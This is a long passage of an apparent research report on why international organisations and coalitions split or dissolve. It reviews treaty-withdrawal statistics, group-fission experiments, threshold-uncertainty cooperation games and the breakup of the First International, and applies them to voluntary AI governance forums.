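The American threat to leave the Universal Postal Union shows how such bargaining can work. Postal services pay each other for delivering foreign mail, and the United States complained that the rates favoured senders in China. It announced its withdrawal in October 2018, which started a one-year notice period. In September 2019 the members agreed to let countries with heavy incoming mail set their own rates sooner. The United States stayed, and no other member left.

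About 90 percent of threats to leave an international organisation end without a withdrawal, but only some of these threats win a concession. Other governments were bluffing or lose an election before they can act. During his first presidency, Donald Trump threatened to leave NATO, the Western military alliance. Other members sped up their increases in military spending, but they had already agreed to these increases in 2014, so it is hard to say how much of the extra spending the threat produced.

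Some departures don't fit the bargaining account well because the members left to save money. Canada left the UN World Tourism Organization, the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Exhibitions Bureau after an austerity budget in the early 2010s. The Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003, when it was short of foreign currency and membership cost about $550,000 a year. It rejoined when its finances improved, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report no reform that prompted its return. Neither country had drifted far from the other members or quarrelled with them.

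A state's return does not prove that it was bargaining either. In 1983 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, complaining of uncontrolled spending. The United Kingdom and Singapore followed. The United States returned in 2003, after UNESCO had cut its budget and overhauled its hiring, but the Bush administration also wanted international support for the Iraq war. It left again in 2018, citing bias against Israel, which left too. The United States came back in 2023, partly to stop China from gaining influence over global standards. In 2025 it announced a third departure, to take effect on 31 December 2026.

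UNESCO's reforms made the first return easier, so bargaining played a part. But the United States left under Ronald Reagan and Donald Trump and returned under George W. Bush and Joe Biden, and its complaints changed each time. It looks more like a member whose preferences shift with its elections than one with a single grievance that UNESCO could have settled. These shifts also make divergence harder to measure, because a country can be an outlier under one president and fairly close to the other members under the next.

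### Whether others follow

Most withdrawals involve one state and one organisation. When exits cluster, the cause is often a war, a revolution or one government's decision to leave several bodies at once. However, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that the exit of an economically or politically powerful state makes further exits more likely.

The UN Industrial Development Organization, which promotes industry in poorer countries, lost two powerful members with very different results. The United States announced its departure in 1995, arguing that the organisation was ineffective and duplicated others' work. The organisation lost a quarter of its budget, cut staff and restructured. These reforms persuaded the United Kingdom and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. But the United Kingdom left in 2012, and eight other states followed over the next five years: Lithuania,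 New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia.

The departures may have been a cascade of the kind that threshold models describe, or nine governments may have reached the same conclusion separately while many European states were cutting their budgets. The order of departures alone isn't enough to tell which happened, although the five-year spread suggests that the governments didn't rush to leave.

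Whaling is a clearer case of a shared grievance, because states reacted to the same decisions and none needed another to leave first. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, after a change in quotas caused discontent. The United Kingdom and Japan had also threatened to leave, but withdrew their threats once the commission adjusted its policies. The Netherlands returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977. Canada and some other states left after the commission agreed on its moratorium in 1982.

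### Whether exits kill organisations

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compiled a record of international organisations from 1815 to 2015 and found that more than a third had ceased to exist. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that in her work small, young organisations and those with broad mandates were more likely to disappear, and that outside shocks such as world wars raised the risk. Many of the organisations that disappeared had successors.

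In their own 2024 analysis, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas did not count mergers and successions as deaths. On this stricter definition, 136 of 532 organisations, about a quarter, died between 1909 and 2014. In an average year, 0.7 percent of the organisations in existence died.

The estimates come from a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the hazard without assuming whether the underlying hazard rises or falls with age. The model compares organisations where a member had just announced its withdrawal with organisations where none had, and adjusts for differences such as region, purpose, size and the world wars. Missing data on some of these reduced the sample to 485 organisations. The coefficients convert into multipliers as follows.

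| Who announced a withdrawal | Coefficient (standard error) | Risk of death multiplied by | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | 0.455 (0.711) | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each additional member | 0.264 (0.341) | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| A founding member | 1.664 (0.669) | 5.3 | 1.4 to 19.6 |
| An economically powerful member | −36.989 (0.288) | almost 0 | not meaningful |

The data contain too few deaths to show whether withdrawals make organisations die sooner. The range in the first row runs from a risk cut by more than half to one more than six times as high, and only about 7 percent of the organisations that died, roughly ten, had ever had a withdrawal. The article's conclusion from this row, that withdrawals do not generally make organisations die sooner, is therefore too strong.

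Founders' exits seem to matter, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. Founders often supply an organisation's purpose and much of its legitimacy. The effect was statistically significant when the researchers dated each exit from its announcement. When they used the year the exit took effect, the estimate had the same sign but was no longer significant. They suggest that members may already have adapted to the loss by then.

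A founder may also leave because an organisation is already failing. The International Tin Council tried to keep tin prices up, but new technology reduced demand, and producers outside the council expanded supply. The United States and Brazil, both founders, declined to sign its new treaty in 1982. Prices collapsed in 1985 and the council ended in 1990. It would probably have failed even if both had signed. In the Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of mostly former French colonies, members disagreed almost from the start about its purpose and about relations with France. One founder left in 1965 and three more in 1974, and the organisation ended in 1985. These disagreements appear to have caused both the exits and the organisation's end.

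The coefficient of −37 for powerful members probably arose because no organisation in the sample died in the year after a rich state left. Statistical software tends to produce such extreme numbers when an outcome never occurs in one of the groups. Taken literally, the coefficient would mean that such an exit almost guarantees an organisation's survival, but over a longer period, five of the 51 organisations that lost an economically powerful member died. The result also lost its statistical significance when the researchers dated exits from the year they took effect. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, and none of them died. It later rejoined six, including the International Labour Organization.

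The article attributes this survival to reform, the return of the powerful state, or closer cooperation among the remaining members. All three explanations are plausible, and the Industrial Development Organization's first crisis is a good example of reform. But a return is partly a consequence of survival, because a state can't rejoin an organisation that no longer exists. The finding that organisations tend to last longer when a departed state returns is therefore weak evidence that returning helps them survive.

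Powerful members can still be indispensable when an organisation needs to control a market. In 1991 Australia, which produced 30 percent of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, announced that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. Its economy was more diversified than those of the other producers, and its policies had often differed from theirs. Like the cartels in the stability test, the association could do little without enough of the producers, and it dissolved after losing other important members and running short of money.

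The League of Nations is the best-known organisation to have lost members before it ended. It had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it dissolved in April 1946. Japan gave notice that it would leave in 1933, after the League's Assembly refused to recognise the state Japan had created in occupied Manchuria. Germany gave notice later that year in a dispute over its right to rearm, and Italy did so in 1937, after the League imposed sanctions on it for invading Ethiopia.

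All three were pursuing rearmament or conquest, which the League existed to restrain, though each could also name a decision it objected to, which makes its departure look at first like a dispute. Japan had occupied Manchuria well over a year before the vote that prompted it to leave. A softer resolution might have delayed its departure but could hardly have reconciled its policy with the League's purpose. Other states, including some in Latin America, left in the late 1930s, when the League was failing to stop one war after another. The departures weakened the League further, but they were at least as much a symptom of its failure as a cause.

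### Nationalism, authority and the American list

Studies disagree on whether nationalism, which commentators often blame, leads states to leave international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no link in data for 1975 to 2014, and point out that nationalist governments are far more common than withdrawals. Most such governments complain about international organisations but stay in them. In 2022, the political scientist Seung-Whan Choi reported that nationalism was an important driver of withdrawals. Its effect is hard to measure partly because nationalism can also produce divergence. If a nationalist government changes its country's policies and then leaves because of the resulting distance, a model that already accounts for that distance may understate nationalism's effect.

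Researchers similarly disagree about authority, meaning an organisation's power to make decisions that bind its members. One theory is that states resent powerful organisations and leave them more often. Benjamin Daßler and Tim Heinkelmann-Wild found support for this in 2021, but Hylke Dijkstra and Farsan Ghassim found no relationship in 2024. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas agree with Dijkstra and Ghassim after running several tests of their own.

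The right to leave complicates these comparisons. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that states which expect to be outvoted demand an exit clause before they join. Suppose a weak state gains 3 points from an organisation's original policies, and the majority can adopt new policies that transfer points from that state to itself. If the weak state has no right to leave, the majority could take 5 points, making it 2 points worse off than if it had never joined. If it can leave, the majority can take no more than 3 points without losing it as a member.

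Among organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that require unanimity, which fits this argument. The organisations most able to impose decisions on a member therefore also tend to make leaving easier, so a simple comparison of exit rates mixes the two effects. Daßler and colleagues point out that an exit clause may have restrained the majority even if nobody has ever used it.

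On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced plans for the United States to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them in the UN system. The number is unprecedented, but only a handful of the 66, including the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the International Tropical Timber Organization, are formal intergovernmental organisations. The United States belongs to about 90 such organisations. Most of the other non-UN entries are looser forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. Some bodies on the list have no member states, such as the United Nations University, which published von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's brief analysing the list.

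The United States chose to leave mostly smaller bodies where it has less influence, many of them concerned with development, the environment or gender. It did not announce that it would leave the UN itself, where it has a veto in the Security Council, or the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. A general change in American policy explains the list much better than a separate decisive quarrel with each of the 66 bodies, and the memorandum determined the date. Some of the departures may never happen, since most of these institutions have waiting periods and a government can change its mind before they end.

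### Applying the figures to voluntary forums

For research on AI bodies, the most useful part of these studies is their methods. They follow coalitions that survived as well as those that broke, and they separate the level of risk from the moment of collapse. Their rates do not carry over to AI forums. If AI forums died at a constant 0.7 percent a year, the rate for treaty organisations, about 93 percent would still exist after ten years. At the 4 percent a month in the example about governments, fewer than 1 percent would. Neither dataset shows where between these extremes a voluntary forum should fall.

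A party that leaves a coalition government usually loses its ministries, and somebody else must then govern the country. Elections also give the parties a common deadline. AI forums have no equivalent to either. A company can stop sending people to meetings without giving up any power, and the others can continue without replacing it. When a company does leave, the bargaining model still gives a reason to check whether a dispute changed what it could get by leaving.

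Treaty organisations function more like AI forums than governments do, but they are harder to leave. A withdrawing state usually has to give six months' or a year's notice, during which the other members can make an offer to keep it. Many voluntary forums require no notice, so their members may threaten to leave less often and drift away more often. The finding that 90 percent of threats do not lead to withdrawal is therefore a poor guide to what these members will do.

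An organisation's size also matters. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas excluded two small organisations from their main analysis because exits had ended them almost by definition. One was the Central Treaty Organization, a military alliance that Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left in 1979, leaving only the United Kingdom. The other was a group of three that became a bilateral arrangement when Venezuela left. Excluding them made sense for a study of large organisations, but an agreement among four AI companies has more in common with the two they excluded.

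An organisation also counts as surviving in this research if it holds just one full meeting in ten years. A forum could therefore lose its most important member, abandon its main aim and still be counted as a survivor. The exit of a powerful state might well make an organisation much less effective, even if it rarely ends one.

The results for founders and powerful members are especially hard to apply to AI. In the treaty data, founders' exits are associated with a higher risk that the organisation dies, and powerful members' exits with a lower risk. The technology companies that provided the Partnership on AI's early grants were powerful, and several were also founders, so the two findings lead to opposite predictions about what happens when one of those founders leaves.

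## Experiments and surveys on how groups split

Governments and treaty organisations don't get into disputes at random, so researchers can't use their records to fully separate the effect of a dispute from the effect of the differences that preceded it. In an experiment, researchers can create small groups, introduce a conflict into only some of them and compare the results. These experiments are less realistic, since most of the participants are students playing for small sums.

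### Conflict and fault lines

Hart and Van Vugt (2006), in *From Fault Line to Group Fission*, studied splits in groups of six. They borrowed the idea of a fault line, a boundary between subgroups whose members are similar in traits such as age, profession or values. Under what they call the weak hypothesis, conflict causes the split and the fault line only determines who leaves with whom. Under the strong hypothesis, the fault line also makes a split more likely. These hypotheses resemble the dispute and divergence explanations respectively, although a fault line can be a difference in age or taste rather than policy.

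In the first of their three studies, they emailed a story to 92 postgraduates at the University of Southampton. Each participant imagined sharing a house with five other students. Depending on the version, the five were all postgraduates or were two postgraduates and three undergraduates. The house was either peaceful or troubled by arguments about housework and late-night noise. The lease was about to end, and a house for three people was available.

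The next study put 104 students in groups of six to play for money. They filled in a questionnaire about their tastes and opinions, and a computer told them, falsely, that their answers resembled either everyone else's or those of only two other members. In each of six sessions, every player received £3 to keep or invest. If at least four invested, all six earned a £5 bonus, but if fewer did, the investors lost their money. The researchers also made up the results, telling some players that their group had won the bonus in four of the six sessions and others that it had won in only two. They then asked each player whether the group should stay together or split into two groups of three.

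In the last study, all 46 participants were in groups that mostly failed and also saw how often each member had supposedly invested. Two members usually invested and three usually did not. For half the participants, the two reliable members were also the two who resembled them.

The table shows the percentage of participants who wanted to split.

| Study and situation | No subgroups | Two subgroups |
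|---|---|---|
| House, peaceful | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| House, arguments | 90.9 | 86.4 |
| First game, mostly successful | 3.7 | 16.0 |
| First game, mostly failing | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Second game, mostly failing | 69.6 | 73.9 |

Conflict had a large effect in both studies that varied it, and subgroups had no detectable effect in any of the three. Hart and Van Vugt concluded that the evidence favours the weak hypothesis. However, each percentage for the first game comes from only about 26 people. In the failing groups, the true effect of subgroups could plausibly be anywhere from a 23 percentage point fall to a 31 point rise. The experiments therefore don't rule out a moderate effect of fault lines on whether a group splits.

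The evidence on who leaves with whom is much stronger. A participant choosing two of five companions at random would pick any given pair 10 percent of the time. In the first game, 84.3 percent of participants chose the two members who resembled them, while 7.5 percent chose the same two when everyone was alike. In the second game, 21.7 percent chose the reliable pair when everyone was alike, and 69.6 percent did when the pair also resembled them. The pair's record of investing was the same in both cases, so likeness accounts for the difference.

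Participants who wanted to split tended to trust the others less, but the researchers did not randomise trust, so low trust may not be the reason they wanted to split. They had invested about as often as those who wanted to stay, so they were not simply cooperators trying to get away from free riders.

Nobody in these studies organised a real departure. Splitting is harder than wanting to split, because several people have to move together. In the first game, about 52 percent of players in failing groups wanted to split. If their preferences were independent, all three members of a given trio would have wanted to split only about 14 percent of the time.

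The participants also could not choose any other remedy. *Free-riders, faultlines, and fissions* (Hart, 2005) examined alternatives, including electing a leader and imposing sanctions. According to Hart and Van Vugt, its participants still preferred splitting the group to leaving on their own or appointing a leader.

After the second game, the researchers moved everyone into a group of three with the partners they had chosen, and investment rose from 63 to 85 percent of opportunities. No group stayed at six for comparison, so the improvement may have come from the smaller size, the choice of partners or just a fresh start. The result is therefore only tentative support for letting a failing coalition divide.

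These results apply best to coalitions in which some members do the work and others don't, as when some companies sign a safety pledge and ignore it. Hart and Van Vugt expect free riding to matter less in political parties and churches, where people mostly split over opinions. They suggest that if the subgroups there match the two sides of the disagreement, fault lines may again determine who leaves with whom. Fault lines might also make a split more likely, depending on the nature and severity of the conflict.

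### The karate club that split in two

Wayne Zachary's *An Information Flow Model for Conflict and Fission in Small Groups* (1977) is the best-known study of a real group splitting along an existing division. Zachary observed an American university karate club from 1970 to 1972. The instructor, whom he calls Mr Hi, wanted to raise the price of lessons, and the club's president, John A., wanted to keep it down. The officers eventually dismissed Mr Hi, and his supporters left and formed a new club around him.

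Zachary used friendships to predict which side each member would take:

1. He identified 34 members who met others outside lessons and drew a link between each pair who did.
2. He gave each link a strength, based on how many of eight settings the pair met in. The settings included university classes, a student bar and tournaments.
3. He treated the links as pipes that carry information between people, with stronger links carrying more.
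4. He looked for the minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total strength whose removal leaves no route between Mr Hi and John A.
5. He predicted that everyone on Mr Hi's side of the cut would follow him and that the others would side with the officers.

A smaller, invented club shows how the cut works. Mr Hi has links of strength 4 to Ann and 3 to Ben, who have a link of strength 2 to each other. John A. has links of strength 4 to Carl and 3 to Dina. The only links between the two circles are Ann's to Carl and Ben's to Dina, each of strength 1, so separating the circles cuts a total strength of 2. Putting Ann on John A.'s side instead would mean cutting her links to Mr Hi and Ben as well as Ben's link to Dina, a total of 7. Every other way to separate the two men cuts at least 4, so the method predicts that Ann and Ben will follow Mr Hi.

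The prediction was right for 33 of the 34 members of the real club, while a coin toss would have got about 17 right. The exception was a man on John A.'s side of the network who joined Mr Hi's club. He was three weeks from his black belt test and would have lost his rank by staying with the officers. Practical interests like his can outweigh friendship, and companies and governments have many of them.

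The fee dispute seems to have divided the club where it was already weakest, as the weak fault line hypothesis predicts. However, the method starts from two known leaders and a split that has already happened, so it can't show whether the club would have divided without the dispute, or how many clubs with similar networks and disputes stayed together.

Zachary's study was observational, and his measure of friendship was not fully independent of the conflict. Some of the eight settings were private studios where Mr Hi taught, so people who trained there were probably already closer to him. Network scientists have since used the club as a standard test for software that finds communities in networks, but their successful results don't replicate Zachary's finding because they come from the same 34 people.

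Researchers could apply the method to a coalition by mapping its members' joint projects, shared funders and earlier joint statements. In AI, the divide between ethics and safety researchers is an obvious candidate for such a line. The map would have to use ties from before the dispute, because members who take the same side soon start signing statements together.

### When a decision seems to change what the group is

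The karate club's members disagreed about money and authority. A church or political party can also divide over a question on which most members have nothing to lose. Sani and Reicher, in *Contested identities and schisms in groups*, studied opposition to the ordination of women as priests in the Church of England. Their study shows how people who identify with the same group can argue about what it stands for, with each side claiming to be faithful to it, whereas one influential theory predicts that such people will come to agree.

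The Church approved the ordination of women in 1992. Supporters could see the decision as an expression of what the Church had always stood for, while opponents could see it as a break with a tradition that the Church had no right to change. The two sides disagreed about what the decision meant as well as whether it was right, so practical compromises could not fully settle the dispute.

Sani and Reicher had earlier interviewed members of the Italian Communist Party, which became the Democratic Party of the Left in 1991. Opponents of the change founded a rival party, Communist Refoundation. According to Hart and Van Vugt, the study concluded that the factions fundamentally disagreed about the party's position after the fall of the Soviet regime. The decision about the party's name and identity triggered the split by forcing members to choose between positions that were already far apart.

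In 2002 Fabio Sani and John Todman turned these ideas into a model, which they tested with a questionnaire for Church of England clergy. It has four steps:

1. The group adopts a new norm or policy.
2. Some members believe that the change undermines the group's identity.
3. They identify less with the group and see it as less united.
4. They become more inclined to leave, particularly if they expect no hearing for their dissent.

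Voice here changes how strongly the other steps lead to a departure. In an invented example, clergy rate from 1 to 7 how much a decision changed the Church and how much they want to leave. Each extra point of perceived change might add 0.1 to the wish to leave among clergy who expect a hearing, and 0.6 among those who expect none. A three-point difference in perceived change would then add 0.3 in the first group and 1.8 in the second.

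The schism model explains how a dispute with small practical effects can cause a large break. It also suggests giving the losing side a secure place, a remedy that doesn't require reversing the decision. The Church of England did this by providing objecting parishes with bishops who did not ordain women. Voice is also central to Hirschman's account of exit, but there a member mainly weighs its chance of changing the policy, while in the schism model a member may value a hearing even with little hope of winning.

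The questionnaire is weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody randomised what the clergy believed about the decision or about their chances of being heard. Someone who already wants to leave may decide afterwards that the Church has betrayed itself, which would produce the same correlation. The questionnaire also measured intentions, and people who say they may leave often stay. The clergy who felt most strongly may already have left, in which case the questionnaire missed them.

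Later work questions how much splits depend on core identity. *Diversity, dissent, and fragmentation in the #MeToo movement* (2024) builds on the schism model but proposes that a group can also fragment when its members share an aim and disagree about how best to achieve it. This could describe many campaigners who want safer AI but differ over whether to work with companies or protest against them. If the proposal is right, agreement on principles protects a coalition less than the original model implies.

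*A theoretical framework for polarization*, also from 2024, argues that the people who drive a splinter group are likely to identify strongly with the parent group. In the schism model, however, members identify less with the group before they leave. Both can be true if the most committed members care most about a change of direction and become disillusioned fastest. A long record of loyal work would then be weak evidence that a coalition member will stay.

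Unlike a priest, a company or government has no single sense of identity, so its staff may feel betrayed by a policy change that its directors consider minor. The schism model therefore probably applies best to campaign groups, whose members join because of what the group stands for, and least well to networks that exist to share technical methods.

### Cooperation when the danger point is uncertain

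A group can also fail without subgroups, insults or disagreement about its purpose. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether people would cooperate to avoid a disaster without knowing exactly how much cooperation was needed. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and randomly assigned them to groups of ten. The instructions did not mention climate change.

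Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, every player lost a large sum, usually about €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

The researchers varied two kinds of uncertainty. In some groups the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20. In others the threshold, the number of chips needed to avoid the loss, was a random number between 100 and 200.

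| What players knew | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (150) and loss | 147 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold (150) only | 144 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 158 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 155 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when groups did not know the threshold for disaster, but uncertainty about the disaster's size did not harm it. The groups that did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others but delivered only about half of what they had pledged.

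The incentives explain why. With a known threshold of 150, a player whose nine partners each contribute 15 chips can complete the total by giving 15 too. This costs €6, of which €0.75 comes back, and prevents a loss of €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The chip costs the player €1 but brings back only €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the return on the chip. The same chip is worth €2 to all ten players together, so contributing it benefits the group but leaves the contributor €0.80 worse off.

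The same arithmetic shows how precisely players must know the threshold. If it lies somewhere in a range of W chips, an extra chip within that range is worth 15/W + 0.05 euros to the player who pays for it. This exceeds the chip's €1 price only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour was highly sensitive around it. Forty percent of groups avoided the loss when the range was 145 to 155, but none did when it was 140 to 160 or wider.

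This collapse is a form of hollowing out. The players could not leave, but when the threshold was uncertain, more than three-quarters of them contributed less than they had pledged. Divergence cannot explain the result, because the players had identical payoffs. By contrast, in each of the two failures with a known threshold, the group fell short because a single player gave far less than promised. A rule that needs nearly everyone's full contribution can therefore fail through one defection, even when 98 percent of players keep their word.

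Cooperation seems to survive better when people deal with one another repeatedly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people at an Australian university played a different version of the game. They played ten rounds in groups of six and could see what the others had contributed. The threshold was either $120 or a random amount between $0 and $240. In two other treatments, an unexpected warning halfway through narrowed the range to $84–156 or $108–132.

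Groups that knew the threshold contributed $119 on average, and groups that faced the widest range of possible thresholds throughout contributed $101. The $101 is about 85 percent of the expected threshold, compared with 51 percent in the German experiment. The chances of avoiding disaster are less useful for comparing the two studies because they depend heavily on the range. A contribution of $101 gives a 42 percent chance when the range starts at zero, while 77 chips give no chance when it starts at 100.

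The narrower warning produced a statistically significant rise in contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding disaster also rose, from 42 to 61 percent, but with only ten groups in each treatment this difference could be due to chance. The wider warning did not help. Hurlstone and colleagues regard the earlier findings as robust, which is fair for the finding that uncertainty does harm but too confident for the finding that a warning helps. They ran the known-threshold groups after the others instead of assigning people to them at random, though the participants looked similar on the characteristics they checked.

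Even after the narrower warning, only 20 percent of groups contributed the $132 needed to remove the risk. Most contributed about $120, which was $2 per player too little.

It is less clear whether knowing the odds helps groups. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some studies in which groups did better when they knew the probability of each possible threshold than when they did not, and others that found no significant difference. The question matters for AI because nobody can give reliable odds for the level of capability at which a system becomes dangerous.

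Students playing for a few euros don't represent governments well, since governments have experts, voters and years in which to negotiate. The players' incentive is more likely to apply outside the lab than the numbers are. A company that doubts its own restraint will decide whether disaster happens has a reason to pledge more than it delivers, even if it supports the agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding incentives that don't depend on the danger point, such as the trade restrictions that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, imposed on countries that hadn't joined.

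### Public support for leaving

Governments also have to consider whether voters will accept a withdrawal. In 2024, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used a survey experiment to study American public support for leaving international organisations. A survey experiment randomises what people read before they answer, so it can test whether an argument changes their opinions. Comparisons between supporters of different parties are still observational, because researchers cannot assign party loyalty at random.

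An experiment of this kind can include people from across a country, which makes its sample more representative than a laboratory full of students. But respondents give an opinion about a decision that someone else will make, and they lose nothing if it turns out badly. A government may ignore public opinion on a body that few voters have heard of, which probably describes most of the 66 on the American list of January 2026. Public support is likely to matter more for a well-known alliance, or when a referendum decides the question, as it did for Brexit.

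## Case histories of the socialist Internationals, 1864–1923

Statistics and experiments compare many groups but reveal little about how any one of them broke up. A case history can establish the order of events, and letters and minutes sometimes show what the members wanted and which alternatives they rejected. But a case history can't show how common such breakups are, or prove what would have happened if someone had decided differently. The First and Second Internationals, two alliances of workers' organisations, are well documented and broke up in very different ways. However, they are famous partly because they broke up, and much of their history comes from writers who took a side.

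### The First International

The International Working Men's Association, now known as the First International, began at a meeting of about 2,000 workers in London on 28 September 1864. *Workers Unite!* (Musto, 2014) describes the founders as a very mixed group. British trade union leaders wanted to stop employers from bringing in foreign workers during strikes, and most did not want to abolish capitalism. Followers of the French thinker Pierre-Joseph Proudhon hoped to change capitalism through cooperatives and cheap credit, and opposed both strikes and political action. A much smaller circle around Karl Marx wanted workers to overthrow capitalism by political means.

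The followers of the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, who became Marx's main opponents, joined the International after its founding. Bakunin joined in 1868, and the General Council, the International's executive in London, admitted his Geneva group the next year. His supporters then helped build the International in Spain and later in Italy.

These groups stayed together for eight years, although they disagreed about strikes, elections, property and the state. Marx drafted most of the main documents and took ideas from each group. Sections could keep their own theories, and Marx wrote in 1870 that the General Council "was not the Pope". The Council also had little power. Individual subscriptions brought it only about £6 to £31 a year between 1865 and 1870, so it couldn't reward loyal members or do much about rebellious ones.

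The Paris Commune, the radical city government that held Paris from March to May 1871, put the first serious strain on the International. The French army killed about 10,000 of the Commune's supporters. Only 17 of its 85 elected representatives belonged to the International, but governments across Europe blamed the International for the rising. Marx wrote a passionate defence of the Commune, *The Civil War in France*, and the General Council published it under the names of all the council's members. Two of them, the trade union leader George Odger and the veteran campaigner Benjamin Lucraft, resigned.

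No trade union withdrew its support after Odger left, though he had drafted the appeal to French workers that led to the founding meeting and his exit might have prompted others. The International grew in Spain, Belgium and Italy, and Musto puts its peak membership, in 1871–72, at more than 150,000. The quarrel was public and bitter, but it was about a text that members did not have to act on.

The next dispute was about what members had to do. Repression made a full congress impossible in 1871, so the General Council called a smaller conference in London that September, where Marx spoke 102 times. The delegates resolved that workers had to form their own political party, and gave the Council broader powers. Only four opposed the resolution on parties, but the 22 delegates did not represent the membership well. Musto regards the conference as little more than an enlarged Council meeting.

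In November the Jura Federation, a group of Swiss sections close to Bakunin, accused the Council of turning a free association into a hierarchy. It wanted the Council reduced to an office that handled only correspondence and statistics. Most of the Spanish sections sided with the Federation. The Belgians, who had tried to mediate in London, became much more critical of the Council, and the Dutch moved away from it. In August 1872 the new Italian federation announced that it would not attend the International's next congress.

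### The Hague Congress

That congress met in The Hague from 2 to 7 September 1872, with 65 delegates. They spent the first three days arguing over who had a right to be there. The French sections had gone underground and Germany had no regular ones, yet both countries had many delegates. Some members of the General Council represented no section. Stekloff, in *History of The First International*, writes as a firm supporter of Marx and counts 40 delegates on Marx's side against 24. But he concedes that the minority had a far larger following than its numbers suggested. Musto thinks the minority represented most of the International's members.

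| Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the need for a workers' party into the rules | 29 | 5 | 9 |
| Let the General Council suspend sections and federations | 36 | 6 | 15 |
| Expel Bakunin | 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Expel James Guillaume, leader of the Jura Federation | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Expel Adhémar Schwitzguébel, also of the Jura Federation | 15 | 17 | 7 |
| Move the General Council out of London | 26 | 23 | 9 |

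The figures in the first two rows come from Stekloff, and those for the expulsions come from Musto. Their counts don't always agree. Musto gives 32 to 6, with 12 abstentions, for the Council's new powers, and treats the vote in the last row as the one for New York. Stekloff reports a separate vote in which New York received 30 votes and London 14.

The case against Bakunin combined a political charge with a personal one. A committee of inquiry found that he had founded a secret organisation, the Alliance, with rules contrary to the International's, but could not prove that it still existed. The committee also accused him of fraud. He had taken an advance of 300 roubles to translate Marx's *Capital* into Russian and had not finished the work. An associate had then threatened the publisher. Stekloff thinks Bakunin was probably innocent of the threat. The committee's chairman admitted he had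 no material proof of guilt, only a moral conviction. Fewer than 40 of the 65 delegates took part in the vote to expel him.

Before the expulsion votes, Friedrich Engels, Marx's closest ally, had proposed moving the General Council to New York, saying that the conflicts in London had become too severe for it to stay there. According to Stekloff, Marx's group also feared a takeover by the Blanquists, French revolutionaries who believed in insurrection by a small, disciplined organisation. The Blanquists had been Marx's allies against Bakunin. According to Musto, Marx would rather see the International end than leave it to his opponents. Some of the minority voted for the move because a Council across the Atlantic would be easier to ignore. The Blanquists walked out, splitting the winning side before the congress ended.

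Nicolaievsky and Maenchen-Helfen (1936), in *The International Workingmen's Association, 1872*, write that everyone at the 1872 congress knew it would be the united International's last. Hindsight probably made their account more definite. Maltman Barry, a delegate on Marx's side, described widespread consternation when Engels made his proposal, and Musto believes most ordinary members didn't realise how serious the conflict was.

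The losing delegates stayed in the organisation and declared that they would maintain administrative relations with the Council while defending the independence of each federation. Musto sees this as a tactic to avoid blame for the split. A week later, Bakunin's supporters and other opponents of the Council met at Saint-Imier in the Swiss Jura. They made a pact of mutual defence and declared that nobody could take away a federation's right to choose its own political course. The Belgians joined them in December, a breakaway British group in January 1873 and the Dutch in February.

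The Belgians and the Dutch had objected to the Council's powers months before anyone left, so a shared grievance explains much of what looks like an exit cascade, as it did in the whaling commission. The pact still mattered because it gave the objectors an alternative to join.

Neither half lasted long. Ten delegates representing 635 members met in Philadelphia on 15 July 1876 and dissolved the New York organisation. The rival International was much stronger at first, with more than 25,000 members in Spain alone, but it held its last congress in 1877.

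### Doctrine, control or personal rivalry

Marx and Bakunin disagreed deeply about doctrine, but that doesn't explain who joined which side of the split, though the split is often described in those terms. Marx wanted workers to win political power and use it to change society, whereas Bakunin wanted to destroy the state at once and feared that a workers' government would become a new ruling class. Yet the Saint-Imier camp, which opposed Marx, soon included British reformists who wanted to contest elections and Belgians who wanted a workers' state. One of the British leaders, John Hales, told the camp's rival congress of 1873 that he opposed anarchy.

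These allies did agree that the General Council in London should not tell them what to do. The struggle for control therefore explains the breadth of the opposition better than doctrine does. It also explains the timing, since the federations had tolerated their theoretical differences for years but rebelled soon after the Council tried to impose a common policy.

Personal rivalry made the conflict nastier. The General Council had objected to a phrase in the Alliance's programme about making social classes equal, because it held that workers should abolish classes. The Alliance changed the wording in 1869 and the Council admitted the group, but Marx went on mocking Bakunin for the phrase. However, Bakunin did not attend the Hague Congress, and the two camps remained apart after he withdrew from public life in 1873. The Belgians also had little reason to break up an organisation over a feud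 between two other men.

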